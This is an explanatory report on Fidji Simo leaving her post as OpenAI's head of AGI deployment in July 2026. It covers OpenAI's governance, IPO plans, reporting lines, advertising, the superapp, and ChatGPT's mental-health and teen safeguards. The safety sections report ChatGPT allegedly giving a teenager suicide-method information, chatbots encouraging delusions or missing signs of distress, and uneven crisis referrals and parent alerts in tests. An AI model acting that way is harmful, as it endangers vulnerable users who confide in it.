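# Fidji Simo's exit as OpenAI's head of AGI deployment, July 2026

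## OpenAI, Fidji Simo and the July 2026 announcement

On 9 July 2026, Fidji Simo, the second most senior executive at the American artificial intelligence company OpenAI, gave up her full-time job as "CEO of AGI deployment" and became a part-time adviser. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people. Simo had been on medical leave since early April. In a statement on the social network X, quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026), she said she was leaving the role because of her health. A chronic illness she had had for seven years had worsened severely, she said, and recovery would take longer than she had expected. The illness is postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), in which the heart rate rises abnormally when a person stands up. Simo had overseen OpenAI's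 products and most of its business operations, and the company divided that work among other executives.

### OpenAI in July 2026

OpenAI trains large AI models and sells products that run on them, including ChatGPT, its best-known chatbot, and Codex, a programming tool. In the message announcing Simo's hiring (OpenAI, 2025), chief executive Sam Altman described OpenAI as a combination of a research laboratory, a product company with hundreds of millions of users, and an infrastructure company that builds the computing systems the other two need. He wrote that each could be a large company of its own.

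Simo's announcement came on the day of a large product launch. According to Platformer's column *OpenAI's big launch*, OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 in three versions that Thursday, merged Codex into the ChatGPT desktop application, retired its web browser, Atlas, and introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself). The result was the "superapp", the single application that Simo had made a priority before her leave.

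OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for research and products, and on 28 October 2025 it announced a reorganisation of both. According to *Our structure*, a page on OpenAI's website, the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit is OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) has ordinary shareholders but must also advance a stated mission and consider the interests of everyone its business affects. The Foundation and the Group have the same mission.

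When the reorganisation closed, the Foundation held 26% of the Group, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years. Its stake alone would not give it control of the Group, but it also has the sole right to appoint every member of the Group's board and to replace any of them at any time.

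How much that control means in practice is disputed, because the two boards have largely the same members. Chronicle of Philanthropy, a trade publication for charities, reported that this overlap had alarmed nonprofit leaders and watchdogs more than any other feature of the Foundation. "That does not speak to independent decision-making," said Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance. The one initial exception was Zico Kolter, chair of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, who sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the Group's board as a non-voting observer. A second director was to move to the same position within a year. Bret Taylor (2025), the board's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the new structure kept "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry".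 That compares OpenAI with its rivals but does not address Bell's concern about independence, because a board can hardly act as a check on a company that nearly all its members also direct.

Altman is OpenAI's chief executive and a director. The nonprofit's board dismissed him in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after investors backed him and employees threatened to leave en masse. Greg Brockman is the company's president. Simo's title also included "CEO", but she ran only one part of the company and reported to Altman.

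OpenAI was also preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. For an American IPO, a company must file a registration statement, form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. In a short notice of 8 June, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had submitted a draft. It said that it had not decided on timing and that the sale "may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

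Later in June the New York Times reported, citing unnamed people involved in the discussions, that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. The original target had been the third or fourth quarter of 2026, according to a summary in The Decoder, a technology news site. Advisers had given Altman a choice between waiting until 2027 for a valuation of $1 trillion and listing sooner for less. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of the report, Altman called any cut to the $1 trillion figure a nonstarter. The company's existing value was variously given as $730 billion and $852 billion. The Paypers, a payments-industry publication, gave the larger figure as the value after a $122 billion funding round in late March 2026, and the smaller figure is the value without that new money.

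On 13 July, four days after Simo's announcement, the investment-data firm PitchBook (2026) found that OpenAI had still not committed to a date for going public. Reuters' remark that she was leaving her role as the company "gears up to go public" is therefore only loosely accurate. The regulator had the draft filing and banks were working on the offering, but if the Times was right, the share sale was at least half a year away.

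### AGI, and why deployment is not development

OpenAI has defined AGI in several ways. Its Charter, a statement of principles, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Jeremy Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role*, gave the company's definition as systems at least as capable as human experts at most economically valuable cognitive tasks. An older OpenAI web page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, uses the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans".

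These definitions would not all be met at the same time. The Charter requires a system to work with little supervision and to outperform people, and it does not limit "work" to desk work. Kahn's version requires only that the system match human experts, and it excludes manual labour. An AI that matched good accountants and lawyers but needed constant direction and could not do manual labour might meet Kahn's definition but not the Charter's. All the definitions describe AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people.

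Simo's organisation offered customers ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's other existing products. Her title did not mean that OpenAI had AGI to deploy. Taylor wrote in October 2025 of the time "before AGI arrives", and Reuters, reporting Simo's exit, described AGI as something the company's executives were still trying to build.

Development is the making of a model, including research, the choice of data and methods, and training. Deployment covers the work of bringing that model to users, from product design and pricing to sales to companies and user support. OpenAI distinguishes the two in its own documents. Its Charter has a passage on using any influence over "AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all, and a separate one on the danger that "late-stage AGI development" turns into a race. The company has long described itself as a "research and deployment company".

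Altman divided the company along roughly this line when he hired Simo. The teams he gave her were, in his words, "responsible for how our research reaches and benefits the world". Research, Compute (the supply of computing power) and Safety Systems continued to report to him. *Fidji Simo*, a short profile in the business magazine Fortune, describes the company as having two parts, one for research and compute and the other for everything that touches the rest of the world.

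Deployment and research are less separate in practice than on an organisation chart, because OpenAI treats deployment as a way to learn about its models. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls this method "iterative deployment". The company releases each level of capability in turn, which gives society time to understand and adapt to it, and learns from how the systems behave in the world. Altman traces the idea to GPT-2, an early language model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) OpenAI had been nervous about releasing. If the method works as he describes, the people who run deployment gather evidence that researchers and safety staff need. They do not direct the research, however, and neither did Simo.

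### Simo's career before OpenAI

None of Simo's earlier jobs were in AI research. She grew up in Sète, a small town in southern France, and earned a master's in management at the business school HEC Paris. According to Fortune (2025), she spent four years at the online marketplace eBay and moved to Facebook in 2011, where she helped lead the advertising programme for the News Feed, the stream of posts that users see first. She became a director of product development in 2014 and worked on mobile advertising. In 2019 she became head of the Facebook app, where her responsibilities included the News Feed, Marketplace, Groups, Video, Stories and advertising.

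Simo joined the board of Instacart, a grocery delivery company, in January 2021 and replaced its founder, Apoorva Mehta, as chief executive seven months later. She took the company through its IPO in September 2023 and pushed hard to expand its advertising revenue. Kahn noted that by May 2025, Instacart's shares had risen 52% since the IPO, compared with 30% for the Nasdaq index. That experience was obviously useful to OpenAI, which wanted to earn more from its very large consumer audience and might soon list its own shares.

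Simo joined OpenAI's board in March 2024 as one of three new directors appointed after Altman's dismissal and return, so she had helped supervise the company for more than a year before she went to work for it. Her name is not on the list of directors that OpenAI published after its October 2025 reorganisation, so she had no board seat to give up when she left her executive job in July 2026.

### How long she held the job

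OpenAI announced the appointment on 7 May 2025, earlier than Altman had planned, because the news had leaked. Simo first had to hand over her role at Instacart, and Hayden Field's *Instacart's former CEO is taking the reins of a big chunk* gave her first day at OpenAI as 18 August. News of her medical leave came on 3 April 2026, when Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* reported on an internal memo in which she expected to be away for "several weeks".

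| Period | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment to first day | 7 May 2025 | 18 August 2025 | 103 days |
| Active work | 18 August 2025 | 3 April 2026 | 228 days |
| Medical leave | 3 April 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 97 days |

Simo held the job for a little under eleven months and was on leave for about 30% of that time, so she worked in it for about seven and a half months. Platformer's "less than a year" is correct if the count starts in August 2025, but the total is fourteen months if it starts when her appointment was announced.

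Simo worked only briefly under the title she gave up. OpenAI hired her as CEO of Applications, a division it created for her in May 2025. In late March 2026, the newsletter The AI Daily Brief reported that her team "has been renamed AGI Deployment", and her leave began within weeks. The Decoder's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as health issues force key executives to step back* called AGI Deployment a "newly created" division, but a renaming fits better with Reuters' later explanation that OpenAI changed her title to reflect its growing focus on AGI research and on the superapp.

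### Errors about her title and her departure

Simo's title as head of AGI deployment was easy to get wrong because it was new and its wording was unfamiliar. In April, Business Chief's *Why is OpenAI Reshuffling its C-suite?* referred to her "AGI development position", and Outlook Business' *OpenAI Restructures Top Team Ahead Of IPO, CMO To Step Down* called her the "AGI development head". These mistakes matter because they put her in charge of making the most advanced models, which was the half of the company that Altman had kept. The Verge's *Fidji Simo steps down from leading OpenAI's AGI work due to illness* used the shorthand "AGI chief", which gives the same impression.

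On the day of the announcement, Reuters corrected Simo's title in an early version of its story, by Fabiola Arámburo. The corrected text reads "CEO of AGI deployment". The correction notice, "corrects Fidji Simo's designation in headline and paragraph 1", does not include the original title.

Her earlier title was also still used after it had changed. On 11 August 2026, Fortune (2026) wrote that she had stepped down as "CEO of Applications". Three days later, another Fortune article (2026) gave the current title. Using the old title is a smaller mistake, since she had held that job and OpenAI had only recently renamed the organisation it was in.

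Other accounts said she was leaving OpenAI altogether. Platformer wrote that she planned "to step down from the company", but added a few lines later that she would become an adviser to it. In *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI* (2026), Emma Hinchliffe, who edits Fortune's coverage of women in business, correctly reported on 10 July that Simo would not return full-time and would "instead become a part-time advisor". Hinchliffe's later piece, about a medical research company that Simo had co-founded, was titled *Fidji Simo had to leave OpenAI* (2026). Readers who saw only that headline would have concluded that her connection with OpenAI was over. In her own statement, which TheWrap's *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Steps Down While Battling Chronic Illness* quoted at length, Simo thanked Altman, Brockman and the board for "offering a way for me to continue contributing to the mission".

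## What the head of AGI deployment controlled

### The division of May 2025

Altman created Simo's job in a message to employees that OpenAI published on 7 May 2025. He described Applications as "a group of existing business and operational teams" and wrote that Simo would help the company's "traditional" functions grow, but he did not list those functions or name any executive who would report to her. He named his own areas as Research, Compute and Safety Systems, and said he would give them more of his time. He also kept authority over Applications and promised to "stay closely involved with key company decisions".

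Kahn reported that the new division brought together the existing teams that built and marketed OpenAI's products and supported its commercial operations. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, already ran much of this work. According to OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), he had taken charge of the business and day-to-day operations in March 2025, including strategy, partnerships and infrastructure. In the same round of changes, Mark Chen became chief research officer, charged with tying research closely to product development. Simo's appointment put her between Altman and Lightcap in the company's hierarchy.

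In *OpenAI Hires Instacart CEO Simo For Major Leadership Role*, Lessin and Efrati cited two people who said Altman had told them he wasn't interested in running the entire company. By August 2025 he was saying so openly, in The Verge's newsletter *The power shift inside OpenAI*. He added a fourth company, made up of new ventures such as robots and devices, to the three he had described in May. "I can't run four companies," he told the newsletter's writer. "It's an open question if I can run one." Simo got the product company and most of the departments that any large business needs.

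### Who reported to her

The same newsletter, written in Simo's first week, described the reporting lines OpenAI was expected to adopt. Several of them changed within weeks.

| Function | Executive | Expected line, August 2025 | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations and sales | Brad Lightcap | Simo | Denise Dresser took over most of his work in April 2026, reporting to Simo |
| Finance | Sarah Friar | Simo | |
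| Product | Kevin Weil | Simo | Weil gave up the post in September 2025 |
| Software engineering | Srinivas Narayanan | Simo | Moved under Lightcap in September 2025; Vijaye Raji took ChatGPT and Codex, reporting to Simo |
| Marketing | Kate Rouch | Simo | Rouch stepped down in April 2026 |
| Staffing | Julia Villagra | Simo | Villagra announced her departure in August 2025 |
| Policy and legal | Not named | Simo | |
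| Research | Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki | Altman | |
| Safety | Johannes Heidecke | Altman | Moved under Chen in March 2026 |
| Scaling, including data centres | Greg Brockman | Altman | Also took on security in March 2026 |
| Consumer hardware | Peter Welinder | Altman | |

The evidence for her side of the table varies in strength. Fortune's *Things are getting weird on OpenAI's leadership team* (2026) confirmed that Friar, the chief financial officer, had reported to Simo since August 2025. In her April 2026 memo, which Field printed in full in *OpenAI's AGI boss is taking a leave of absence*, Simo treated operations, sales and marketing as part of her organisation. The evidence is weaker for policy, legal and staffing because it comes mainly from the August newsletter, which described a plan.

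Engineering changed first, in September 2025, when OpenAI paid $1.1 billion for Statsig, whose tools let developers test two versions of a feature against each other. OpenAI announced in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* that Raji, Statsig's founder, would lead engineering for ChatGPT and Codex under Simo. Narayanan took charge of technology for business products and reported to Lightcap, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI Starts Building Out Its Applications Team With New CTO* (2025), a summary of The Verge's coverage. Weil stopped being chief product officer in the same reshuffle, so he held that post under Simo for only a few weeks.

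Simo's authority over finance was weaker than the table suggests. Friar, the chief financial officer, reported to her, and Fortune asked whether this was strange, since a CFO normally reports to the chief executive. Fortune also relayed a report that Altman had left Friar out of important financial meetings. The company's largest financial decision was the IPO, and the reported disagreement over it was between Friar and Altman, not Simo. Altman wanted to list in 2026, and Friar doubted that the company would be ready.

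Hinchliffe put Simo's share of the workforce at "more than half", and Fortune, in its profile of her, put it at "nearly two-thirds". The Information, a technology news site, counted roughly 4,500 employees on 26 March 2026. Together, these figures suggest that she managed between about 2,250 and 3,000 people. The upper figure is about as many people as the whole company employed when she arrived.

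In a March 2026 interview with Business Insider, Simo said she had the responsibilities of a chief executive so that she could run her part of the company "with autonomy". She said Altman deferred to her unless he had a strong view, in which case they would "debate it out". *Business Insider Profiles Fidji Simo, OpenAI's 'CEO of Applications'* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, quoted these remarks with some suspicion of any company that has two CEOs, and judged that Simo did not seem to be Altman's equal. Her account supports that judgement, since it leaves Altman to decide which questions he cares about.

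The products Simo ran were also limited by the supply of computing power, which Altman's side of the company controlled. In late 2025 she told Zoë Schiffer of Wired that she wanted to give every user Pulse, which prepares a personal briefing from their calendar and past chats (*OpenAI's Fidji Simo Plans to Make ChatGPT Way More Useful*). OpenAI could offer it only to Pro subscribers because it didn't have enough chips, and she said ten other products were in the same position.

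### From Applications to AGI deployment

Altman announced a reorganisation to staff on 24 March 2026. Simo's product organisation became AGI Deployment as part of it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. The Information reported that Altman had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres. Safety moved into Chen's research organisation and security into Brockman's scaling organisation, according to The AI Daily Brief, so neither went to Simo.

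This undid part of the arrangement of May 2025, when Altman said Safety Systems would report directly to him and get more of his attention. Ten months later, the safety teams reported to him through an executive who also ran research, so the people who tested models for dangerous abilities had the same superior as the people who built them. Simo's organisation was still separate from both.

Simo's title changed at about the same time. Business Insider's profile, which appeared by 31 March, still called her CEO of Applications. On 3 April Field called her CEO of AGI deployment and said she had been CEO of Applications "until recently". Fortune took the new title as a sign of how much her role had expanded. *OpenAI AGI高管因病离职 公司推超级App* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 中财网, instead connected it with the company's push towards AGI and a single superapp. The second explanation fits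 the events better, because the title changed within days of her confirming the superapp, and the teams that changed hands in the reorganisation went to Chen and Brockman. Her work had grown since 2025, but the new title did not give her control of research, safety or computing power.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Simo had worked on advertising at Facebook and Instacart, and OpenAI expected her to do it again. In September 2025, a month after Simo started, *OpenAI is looking for an ads chief* (Heath, 2025) reported that she was meeting candidates, including some former Facebook colleagues, to lead a new team that would bring ads to ChatGPT. The person she hired would oversee all the ways OpenAI made money from its products.

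The commercial case for advertising rested on the size of ChatGPT's audience. When Schiffer interviewed Simo, ChatGPT had 800 million users a week and OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year. Every answer uses computing power, whether or not the user pays, and advertising can earn money from people who will never subscribe. Simo said advertising works best when people already intend to buy something, and that many were coming to ChatGPT for shopping advice.

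She said OpenAI first had to make ChatGPT good at helping people find and compare products, and at that time it did not recommend products for payment. She also said that people often dislike advertisements because of how their data is used, so ChatGPT would need "a very different model" from earlier advertising businesses. That condition was hard to meet because people confide in ChatGPT about their work, health and private thoughts.

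OpenAI had introduced advertising into ChatGPT by early April 2026. *Fidji Simo's medical leave from OpenAI* (Hinchliffe, 2026) lists this first among the changes Simo had brought about in less than a year, and also includes ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for medical questions.

### "Side quests" and the turn to business customers

Advertising arrived when the consumer business was already slowing. ChatGPT's growth slowed at the end of 2025 and OpenAI missed its internal revenue targets, according to *Фіджі Сімо залишає посаду №2 в OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report on Simo's exit. The audience was still growing. On 3 April 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told Field that the company had "nearly 1 billion users". If that figure counts weekly users, as the earlier 800 million did, the audience grew by less than a quarter in about five months.

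Anthropic, a rival AI company, was meanwhile winning business customers, especially with its programming agent Claude Code. At a company-wide meeting in the second week of March 2026, Simo told employees, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," using a video-game term for optional tasks outside the main story. Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise* quoted the remark from the Wall Street Journal. Simo also called Anthropic's gains a "wake-up call" and said that OpenAI had to "nail productivity", above all for businesses.

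Simo gave the instruction, but she did not decide alone what it would apply to. Arámburo reported for Reuters on 16 March that leaders including Altman and Chen were choosing which areas to cut and would tell staff in the coming weeks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop 'Superapp' Push*, Altman had already declared an internal "code red" in late 2025 and told the company to stop spreading itself so widely. Altman himself announced to staff on 24 March that OpenAI would close its video app, Sora. One would expect this if computing power, which he controlled, was the scarce resource.

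The instruction to have fewer projects, in place by March 2026, reversed Simo's own earlier approach. When Schiffer asked her in 2025 whether OpenAI was attempting too much, she said the solution was to hire, so that each project had the best possible leader and nobody had to work on fifteen of them.

Codex was the main product to gain. It had 2 million weekly users in mid-March 2026, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI pivots to enterprise and coding* (2026), or one for every 400 people who had been using ChatGPT each week a few months before. OpenAI was choosing the customers it thought would pay over the larger audience. Tech Brew's *OpenAI's new main quest is an old one* (2026) also described the change as a sign of where the real money in AI was. Simo had seen room for growth in products for companies in 2025, when she told Schiffer that ChatGPT Enterprise was "a very thin layer" compared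 with what OpenAI could build, such as agents for every industry.

Dresser, the chief revenue officer, turned this into a sales plan. In a memo described in The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new Spud model*, she told staff to stop thinking of OpenAI as a company with separate product lines. A business might start with ChatGPT, Codex or OpenAI's models inside its own software, and OpenAI would then try to sell it the rest. Her stated aim was to make OpenAI "harder to replace" by getting customers to use several of its products.

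### The superapp

Simo also wanted to combine ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser in one desktop application. In August 2025, *The power shift inside OpenAI* had counted ChatGPT as the company's only application, but by March 2026 Simo was telling employees in a memo that OpenAI had too many. She wrote that the fragmentation had slowed the company down and made it harder to reach the quality it wanted, according to TechSpot's account of a Wall Street Journal report.

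OpenAI had a commercial reason to combine the products. Atlas ran only on Macs and Codex was a tool for programmers, but a single application would put both in front of the hundreds of millions of people who already used ChatGPT. According to eWeek, OpenAI also planned to steer users towards the services of partners such as the design company Canva and the travel site Booking.com. This would give it a part in purchases and bookings.

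Brockman gave a technical reason in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said that OpenAI had settled the debate over how far text models could go and that they would lead to AGI. A company that believes this has little reason to keep separate models and products for video, browsing and programming. Simo explained on X that companies go through phases of exploration and refocusing, and that when a new bet such as Codex starts to work, they should put more into it.

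OpenAI released the superapp on 9 July 2026, less than four months after Simo's memo, and she was on leave for most of that time. 中财网 reported that the agent released with it was meant to let office workers use powerful programming tools without high costs.

### The purchase of TBPN

Simo's last large decision before her leave was OpenAI's purchase of TBPN, an online talk show about the technology industry, which she announced on 2 April 2026. In a memo quoted by Field, she wrote that the company wanted to "help create a space for a real, constructive conversation" about the changes that AI brings. Fortune called the acquisition a surprise and counted it, with the superapp, among the consequential decisions she had driven.

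OpenAI had reasons to want better publicity. Its agreement with the Pentagon had caused controversy inside and outside the company, it had just dropped Sora, and its chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, had left in January. But Simo bought the talk show about three weeks after telling employees to give up side quests, and it looks very much like one, though a talk show needs few of the chips and researchers for which OpenAI's projects were competing. The purchase also made OpenAI the owner of a news programme that covered OpenAI and its rivals, so viewers had reason to wonder how freely its hosts could criticise either. Simo announced her medical leave the day after the purchase, before she could show what she meant to do with the programme.

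## The safety questions that came with the job

Running ChatGPT also made Simo responsible for much of the harm the product could do. Some dangers of AI come from a model's abilities, such as being able to explain how to make a biological weapon. These abilities are dangerous in any application, and OpenAI tests for them under its Preparedness Framework. Other harms come from a company's choices about how to design a product and who to offer it to. A chatbot that answers a lonely teenager at any hour, remembers what he confides and never suggests a break can harm him even if the model has no unusual abilities. Remedies include age limits, default settings, reminders, alerts to parents and rules on advertising.

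Simo was mostly responsible for addressing these product harms, but she did not control every remedy. Teaching a model to respond better to a suicidal user takes further training, and the research and safety teams were in Altman's half of the company. Hinchliffe reported that Greg Brockman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, took over much of Simo's role after she stepped down, but did not specify which of them would be responsible for these harms.

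### The Wired interview

Simo said in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Plans to Make ChatGPT Way More Useful* (Wired, 17 November 2025) that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had not done well at "anticipating the risks that our products would create in society". Paoli (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo says Meta’s team didn’t anticipate risks of AI products* that she had headed the Facebook app herself, so she was partly criticising her own work. Meta did not immediately respond to him. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it had designed its platforms to addict children, according to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report.

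Simo said her first two initiatives at OpenAI were mental health and jobs. For jobs, the company planned to certify 10 million workers in the use of AI and to open a marketplace where they could find employers. She used mania to show why the mental health work was hard. A user may send a cheerful message saying he feels on top of the world and hasn't slept for two days, which a clinical psychologist would recognise as a symptom. But if ChatGPT raises the possibility of mania with someone who is merely excited, it insults a healthy adult.

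Her account of OpenAI's method was closer to what she criticised at Meta than she seemed to notice. She said new behaviours appeared every week with the features OpenAI launched, and that the company tried to catch as many of the bad ones as it could and then refine its models. This approach finds harm after release rather than anticipating it. She gave a similar answer about Sora, the video app, saying she thought its safety features at launch were "pretty good" and that OpenAI was learning from feedback. When the interviewer asked about the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, Simo said she hadn't been "educated in that fear" before she began looking into OpenAI.

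### Users in mental distress

A chatbot can encourage a delusion, miss signs that a user is suicidal, or take the place of people who might have helped. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

On 2 September 2025, two weeks after Simo's first day, OpenAI published its plans for the next 120 days. It had begun sending conversations showing acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said followed safety guidelines more consistently. More than 90 physicians in 30 countries would advise the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI then retrained ChatGPT's default model, gave users more access to crisis hotlines and added reminders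 to take a break.

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week.

| Sign of distress, October 2025 | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Fall in poor responses, OpenAI's estimate | Fall in poor responses, clinicians' ratings |
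|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | about 80% | 42% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the number of people whose messages suggested emotional dependence or plans for self-harm in the "millions". The last two rows represent 2.4 million different people only if nobody is in both. The estimates are also uncertain because these conversations are rare. OpenAI compared detecting them to screening for a disease that one person in 10,000 has, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Paoli attributed similar figures to an audit by the medical journal BMJ, but they came from OpenAI's own analysis.

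The two columns on improvement measure different things. OpenAI estimated how often responses in real conversations broke its own guidelines, comparing the new model with the GPT-5 of 15 August 2025. The clinicians rated responses to difficult conversations, comparing the new model with the older GPT-4o, and agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Both results suggest that ChatGPT responded better, but neither shows whether fewer users came to harm. The clinicians' ratings are more convincing because OpenAI did not do the grading.

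OpenAI's audience has grown since then. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new estimate of the share in distress. By September the company had over a billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the 2025 share still held, about 1.5 million people a week would now show signs of suicidal planning or intent. But OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed. MentalHealthBench is a set of realistic test conversations that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts. It is open, so outsiders can run it on models from OpenAI and its rivals.

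In the February update, OpenAI also promised a "trusted contact" feature, which it launched later in 2026. It lets an adult user name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user seems to need support. In September, *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported that a person in crisis might struggle to set it up.

The most serious criticism has come in lawsuits. By February, a California court had combined several mental health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment and said initial filings often left out relevant circumstances.

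### Children and teenagers

Simo described mental health as a priority she chose on arrival, but OpenAI was also under legal pressure. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued the company for wrongful death. They said ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025). OpenAI introduced the parental controls after the lawsuit, and Paoli credited Simo with overseeing their introduction.

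OpenAI made parental controls available to all ChatGPT users on 29 September 2025 (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). Either a parent or a teenager can invite the other to link accounts. The parent can then block ChatGPT at certain hours, switch off its memory, voice or image generation, and keep the teenager's conversations out of model training. When software detects a possible risk of self-harm, a small team reviews the case, and if the reviewers see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification (*Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua*, 2025, the Indonesian page for the same announcement).

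Parental controls do not protect teenagers who never link an account, so on 20 January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is active and how usage changes over time. If the model predicts that the user is under 18, ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, depictions of self-harm and content about extreme dieting. Adults misclassified as minors can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company.

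OpenAI extended these measures after Simo stepped down. On 13 July it began alerting parents when it banned a linked teenager's account for violent activity, and on 18 August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study tools that it switches on for 13- to 17-year-olds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. At the launch, Ann O'Leary, vice president of global policy, and Allison Mishkin, head of child development, spoke for the company on child safety. Ortutay (2026) interviewed both for *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*. Their titles suggest that the policy staff now handle part of the child safety work.

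The most detailed criticism came from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that had worked with OpenAI on the parental controls. On 7 October its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The testers had sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after.

To test the alerts, the institute created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and held conversations of up to an hour that were explicit about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. No parent's account received an alert. Several weeks of other tests produced four alerts. One came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another came three days after. The other two, which came after the launch, arrived within an hour. OpenAI replied that the testing did not "accurately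 reflect" how its safeguards worked, because alerts start only about three hours after the accounts are linked. The institute answered that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. It concluded that alerts depend on an account's history and not on the severity of what a teenager writes, but four alerts are little evidence of what triggers them. The test does show that a parent who has just linked an account cannot rely on an alert.

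The institute also repeated 201 prompts that, in psychiatrists' judgment, called for ChatGPT to point the user to help. The share of answers that gave a crisis hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it, and from 88% to 77% for prompts about suicide and self-harm. The share of responses that urged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The institute acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen version did not necessarily cause the drop in hotline referrals. ChatGPT generally refused to give methods of self-harm or to take part in sexual role play.

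Age prediction did worse. Testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and, over seven days, sent about 1,000 prompts on middle school, puberty and summer camp. ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version, even after they said they were 13 and it repeated the age back. A week is a short trial for a system that analyzes usage over time, but the system should respond sooner when a user says he is 13. The institute discloses in the web version of its report, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), that some of its money comes from companies whose products it evaluates.

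OpenAI published its own figures the same day. Teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. When a break reminder appeared, teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of conversations. Geo News described this last figure as an attempt to show that the measures worked. The figure is weak evidence without a comparison, because some of those users would have stopped anyway.

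The courts may demand more. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over the safety of minors, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026).

### The planned adult mode

In October 2025 Altman said ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who verified their age. He defended the plan as a matter of adult freedom and told critics that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). The company said it would treat users as under 18 if it was not confident of their age.

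At a press briefing on 11 December, Simo said she expected "adult mode" to debut in the first quarter of 2026 and that OpenAI first wanted to get better at predicting ages, according to Peters (2025), in *ChatGPT’s ‘adult mode’ is expected to debut in Q1 2026*. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* named Altman as the feature's backer.

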